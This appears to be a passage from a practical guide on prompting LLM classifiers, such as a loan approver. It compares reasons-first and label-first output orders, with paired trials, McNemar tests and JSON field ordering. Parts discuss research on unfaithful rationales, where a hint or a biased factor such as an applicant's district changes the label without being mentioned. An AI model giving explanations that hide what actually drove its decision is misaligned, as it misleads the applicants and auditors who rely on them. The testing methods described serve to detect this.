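This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each run independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 runs would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. So a score near 0.9 is compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of 87% of its explanations, and the applicant who asks why the lender refused her gets only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone wouldn't explain why the score barely rises for other hints in the small models. But a hint with a 1% chance of being mentioned in each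 run would reach only 15% after 16 runs, which would look nearly flat on the same graph.

Their third argument is stronger. They separate two routes by which a hint can change an answer: directly from the prompt, or through the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.05 without the hint. They can add the hint but keep the old reasoning, or remove the hint but keep the reasoning written under its influence:

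| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.05 | |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 | Direct: +0.20 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 | Through the reasoning: +0.40 |

In the third row, the model never sees the hint, so only the reasoning could have raised the probability. Zaman and Srivastava found this effect in all their small models when the hint was the professor's opinion, and in Qwen3-32B on one of two sets of questions. The reasoning affected the answer even when it didn't mention the professor.

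That is good evidence of causal dependence, but the loan classifier biased against one district would also pass this test with a rationale that never mentions the district. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't show the reasoning was invented afterward, but reasoning that omits the hint still doesn't tell a reader what changed the label.

Their measurements also have limits. When they checked their judge model against human annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They therefore repeated the first set of tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. Qwen3-32B also behaved differently from the small models when the hint was in the metadata. In that case, its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely, so any push towards that answer must have come directly from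 the prompt.

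## How can a team test which order suits its own cases?

A team can run both orders on the same cases and compare the labels case by case. This *paired trial* needs cases that people have already labelled, and only the order should differ between the prompts.

### Setting up the trial

1. Draw cases at random from those the classifier will handle. Leave out any that the team used while writing the prompt, and have people label the rest before they see the model's labels.
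2. Write three prompts that differ only in their output instruction, as in the table below.
3. Run every case through all three, with the same model version and settings.
4. Decide before looking at the results which comparison will settle the choice.

| Prompt | Output instruction |
|---|---|
| Explain-first | Give your reasons in two sentences. Then write approve or refuse. |
| Decide-first | Write approve or refuse. Then give your reasons in two sentences. |
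| Label only | Write approve or refuse and nothing else. |

The label-only prompt shows whether asking for reasons changes accuracy at all.

The rest of the prompt has to be the same for both orders, because small differences can matter more than the order. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026), models assigned reading levels to texts. Removing the definitions of the levels from the prompt lowered the rank correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's levels and the correct ones from 0.598 to 0.465. Longer instructions can also lower accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of hard maths problems when the prompt told it only to think step by step, but 80.7% when a longer prompt listed what its prose answer should cover. The two-sentence limit keeps the explanations similar in length, but the team should still count the tokens in each one,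 since models don't always obey such limits.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much like this on two models that read images as well as text. The trial kept the instructions and output format the same and changed only the order. One task was to label a sentence as entailment, neutral or contradiction, given a picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the order changed F1 by about a point or less on entailment and neutral. On contradiction, F1 was 79.2% with the reasons first and 52.1% with the label first. After training on explanations in both orders, the model scored one point higher on contradiction with the label first.

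On another task, Qwen had to choose which of two images matched a caption:

| Position of the right image | Correct, reasons first | Correct, label first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Average accuracy was almost the same with either order, but Qwen chose the second image much more often when the label came first. A team that compared only overall accuracy would have missed this.

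### What to record

To measure accuracy, the team can record the model's label and the correct label for each case, along with any output that the software couldn't read. Liang and colleagues found more unreadable outputs when the reasons came first, including replies that none of the options was right. Leaving these out may make the order that fails on the hardest cases look more accurate than it is. It is safer to count them as errors and report how many there were.

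To measure stability, a team can run perhaps 100 of the cases five times with each prompt and record the label and the main reason each time. These runs also provide a baseline for comparing the orders. If two explain-first runs give different labels for 8% of cases, and the two orders differ on 9%, that difference is mostly ordinary variation.

To test faithfulness, a team can start by keeping the full text of every output and checking whether the reasons support the label. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that ratings written before the reasons sometimes didn't match them, while ratings written after an analysis did. Reasons can match a label without being faithful, so the team also needs to change some facts in the cases and run them again.

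### Is a two-point gap real?

Suppose a trial on 1,000 cases gives these results:

| | Decide-first right | Decide-first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-first right | 820 | 60 |
| Explain-first wrong | 40 | 80 |

Explain-first is right on 880 cases and decide-first on 860, a gap of two percentage points. *McNemar's test* uses only the 100 cases that one order got right and the other got wrong, with *b* = 60 and *c* = 40:

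χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 100 = 4.0

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the test approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A common *continuity correction* allows for this by subtracting 1 from the difference:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 100 = 3.61

Now *p* is about 0.057, just over the threshold. The exact coin-toss calculation used for ChatGPT's film reviews also gives 0.057. The evidence is the same whichever version of the test the team uses, so it should treat the gap as borderline and not pick the version that gives the answer it prefers.

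A range is more informative than "significant" or "not significant" alone. The approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, so explain-first might be almost no better or might prevent about 40 errors per 1,000 cases. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a range for a different paired comparison, along with the difference and an exact McNemar *p*-value.

A larger trial would help. If the orders really differ on 10% of cases and those cases split 60 to 40 in favor of one order, a trial of 1,000 cases has only about an even chance of reaching significance. About 2,000 cases would raise that chance to roughly 80%.

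The pairing also matters, because *p* would be about 0.18 if the team treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of 1,000 cases. Dylan Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, had GPT-4o answer reasoning questions in both orders. Accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlapped, but a paired test gave *p* < 0.01. Castillo ran each question three times and treated its three answers as one cluster, because repeating a question does not add a new one.

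Testing many prompts produces some significant results by chance. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran 144 McNemar tests of whether a required output format changed accuracy. If formats had no effect, about seven tests would be significant by chance, but 76 were significant. A team that tries ten prompts and finds one significant gap should repeat that comparison on new cases.

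### Changing two facts

The team can also run a small check of whether the rationales are faithful. For a given case, the team writes two altered versions, one that changes a fact cited as decisive in the rationale and one that changes a fact absent from it. The team then gives the model each version in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer isn't in the context.

Suppose the model refuses the loan applicant and writes that her debts are over the 40% limit. In one version of her application, the team lowers her debts to 30% of her income. In the other, it changes only her district. Each change should be one that could plausibly reverse the label. If the team raised her debts instead, the model would refuse her again whether or not the debts had mattered.

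The table gives invented results for 50 refusals in each order:

| Cited fact changed | Unmentioned fact changed | Explain-first cases | Decide-first cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | Label stays | 33 | 30 | The rationale fits the model's behaviour |
| Label flips | Label flips | 4 | 4 | The cited fact mattered, but so did one the rationale left out |
| Label stays | Label flips | 2 | 3 | The rationale is misleading |
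| Label stays | Label stays | 11 | 13 | Another reason may be enough for refusal, or the change was too small |

The difference between 33 and 30 is too small to favour either order. Changing the unmentioned fact flipped the label in six explain-first cases and seven decide-first cases. The team should investigate these cases whichever order it chooses, but it should first rerun the unchanged cases, because with sampling some labels will flip even when the input stays the same.

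The last row doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets when it explained the refusal. That reason was true, but the family would still be ineligible if it reduced its assets and reapplied.

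Fixed rules, not the model, made these decisions, but the same thing can happen when a model decides. If the label stays the same, the team can change all the cited facts together and then look for other grounds for refusal. It can also ask the model for every reason from the start. When Arunkumar V asked for every reason, the share of explanations that cited enough facts to reverse the decision rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had scored below 90%.

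### How the intended order gets lost

A model may write the label first even when told to give reasons first. Software often needs the output in JSON, a format with named fields, and a *schema* specifies which fields to include. The model writes the fields one after another, so their order determines whether the reasons or the label comes first.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how output formats affect accuracy in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. On a task that required joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. All its JSON-mode responses put "answer" before "reason", so the model answered without reasoning first. On four classification tasks, JSON mode mostly did as well as the other formats, and sometimes better.

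Model providers have handled field order differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by a user in *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, the output follows the schema's order, but the user adds that OpenAI's test page sometimes rearranged the schema itself. Gemini used to sort fields alphabetically by default, according to its documentation as quoted in *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. This probably explains why, in *Output order in structured outputs*, Gemini filled in "primary_categories" before "reasoning" when a developer wanted "reasoning" first. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" reversed the order. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that Gemini 2.5 and later models keep the schema's order.

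*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that the wording of field names can change accuracy even when the structure stays the same, so both prompts in a trial should use the same names. The team should also check the order of the fields in the raw output. Castillo's program did this automatically and rejected any response with the fields in the wrong order.

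The effect of field order depends on the task. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* describes a test in which four OpenAI models identified the style of paintings. The order changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. In a harder version, the models also had to use the style's number to pick a string of a certain length. Putting the reasoning first raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 3.9% to 10.2%, while the other three models' accuracy changed by less than two points.

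Some formats leave no room for reasons. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers to hard maths problems through a function call, in which the model fills in the inputs to a program. The model wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

The required format can also lower accuracy in both orders. Lee and colleagues found that in open models most of the loss came from asking for the format. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing the format during generation caused more of the loss in its three models, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.3 points. The recent closed models that Lee and colleagues tested mostly lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format. A team can check for this loss in its own model by also running some cases in free text and comparing the accuracy.

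The program that reads the output can introduce errors too. As *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains, the simplest way to extract the label is to search the text for a class name. Suppose an explain-first model writes, "Her steady job is a reason to approve, but her debts are over the limit. Refuse." A program that takes the first class name will record "approve". Taking the last one would fix this but could misread decide-first outputs, so a separate label field is safer.

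A limit on output length that cuts an answer short removes the label from an explain-first answer but not from a decide-first one. Reasoning traces can also use up the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes an implausibly low score of 0.272 for a Qwen model to reasoning that the limit had cut short.

When a model produces a reasoning trace, the trace comes before both the label and the stated reasons, whichever order the team chooses, and the team can't always turn it off. Thieffry and Martinc left gpt-oss out of their label-only results because its lowest setting reduces reasoning but doesn't remove it. If the team plans to use a model with reasoning on, the team should run the trial that way and record the number of reasoning tokens.

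### Combining the orders

A team doesn't have to choose just one order. Suppose the instructions and case take 600 tokens, each explanation 100 and each label 5. The costs per case, without hidden reasoning, are roughly:

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 600 | 105 |
| Reasons, label, fresh explanation | 1 | 600 | 205 |
| Label, then explanation in a second call | 2 | 1,205 | 105 |
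| Both orders | 2 | 1,200 | 210 |
| Both orders, then a third call to decide | 3 | 2,010 | 315 |

With *reasons, label, fresh explanation*, the model can reason freely before giving the label and then write a clear explanation for the reader. Fan tested a related design in which models solved maths problems in plain prose and then put the solution into JSON. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost to the JSON format and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. But the fresh explanation may leave out something that mattered in the first set of reasons, so the team should keep both.

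*Separate calls* save money when few people ask for reasons. If 2% of applicants do, the average is 1.02 calls and about 7 output tokens per case. But in the second call, the model may have to justify a wrong label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that rationales for wrong labels were often repetitive and confused, and reflected misreadings of the text. A strained explanation can therefore be a sign that the label is wrong, though a model may also justify a wrong label fluently.

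A team that runs both orders can send the cases where their labels differ to a human reviewer. In the McNemar example, with only two possible labels, the reviewer would see 100 cases. If the reviewer always decided correctly, accuracy would rise from 88% with explain-first to 92%. The reviewer would not see the 80 cases that both orders got wrong.

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, compared the orders on four multiple-choice tests with four models of the time. They agreed on 66 to 90% of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's disagreements included a question about when to watch out for vampires. With the answer first, it said that vampires aren't real, which was the right option. With the reasons first, it worked through the folklore and chose "at night". (The paper's appendix prints the two instructions under each other's headings, a mix-up that a team should check for in its own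 trial.)

A team can also use Xie's figures to estimate how many errors this check catches. On 1,000 logic questions, Claude's answers differed between the two orders about 130 times. The answer-first order was wrong on about 81 of those questions (62%) and about 194 of the other 870 (22%). Disagreement was a useful warning, but a person who reviewed every disagreement would have seen only 29% of the answer-first errors.

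Xie had the model, instead of a person, read both answers and choose a final one in a third call. This raised accuracy on these questions from 72.5% to 73.4%. When both orders had given the same wrong answer, the model nearly always kept it, so a team can save money by making the third call only when the orders disagree.

The two orders can also agree because they share a bias. In Liang and colleagues' image test, LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly always chose the first image. When the second image was correct, the model's answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time, but each order was right on 0.8% of the items.

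Before adopting this check, a team should compare it with sampling the same prompt twice, which takes the same number of calls. If the repeated runs catch as many errors for the same amount of human review, the team doesn't need to maintain two prompts.
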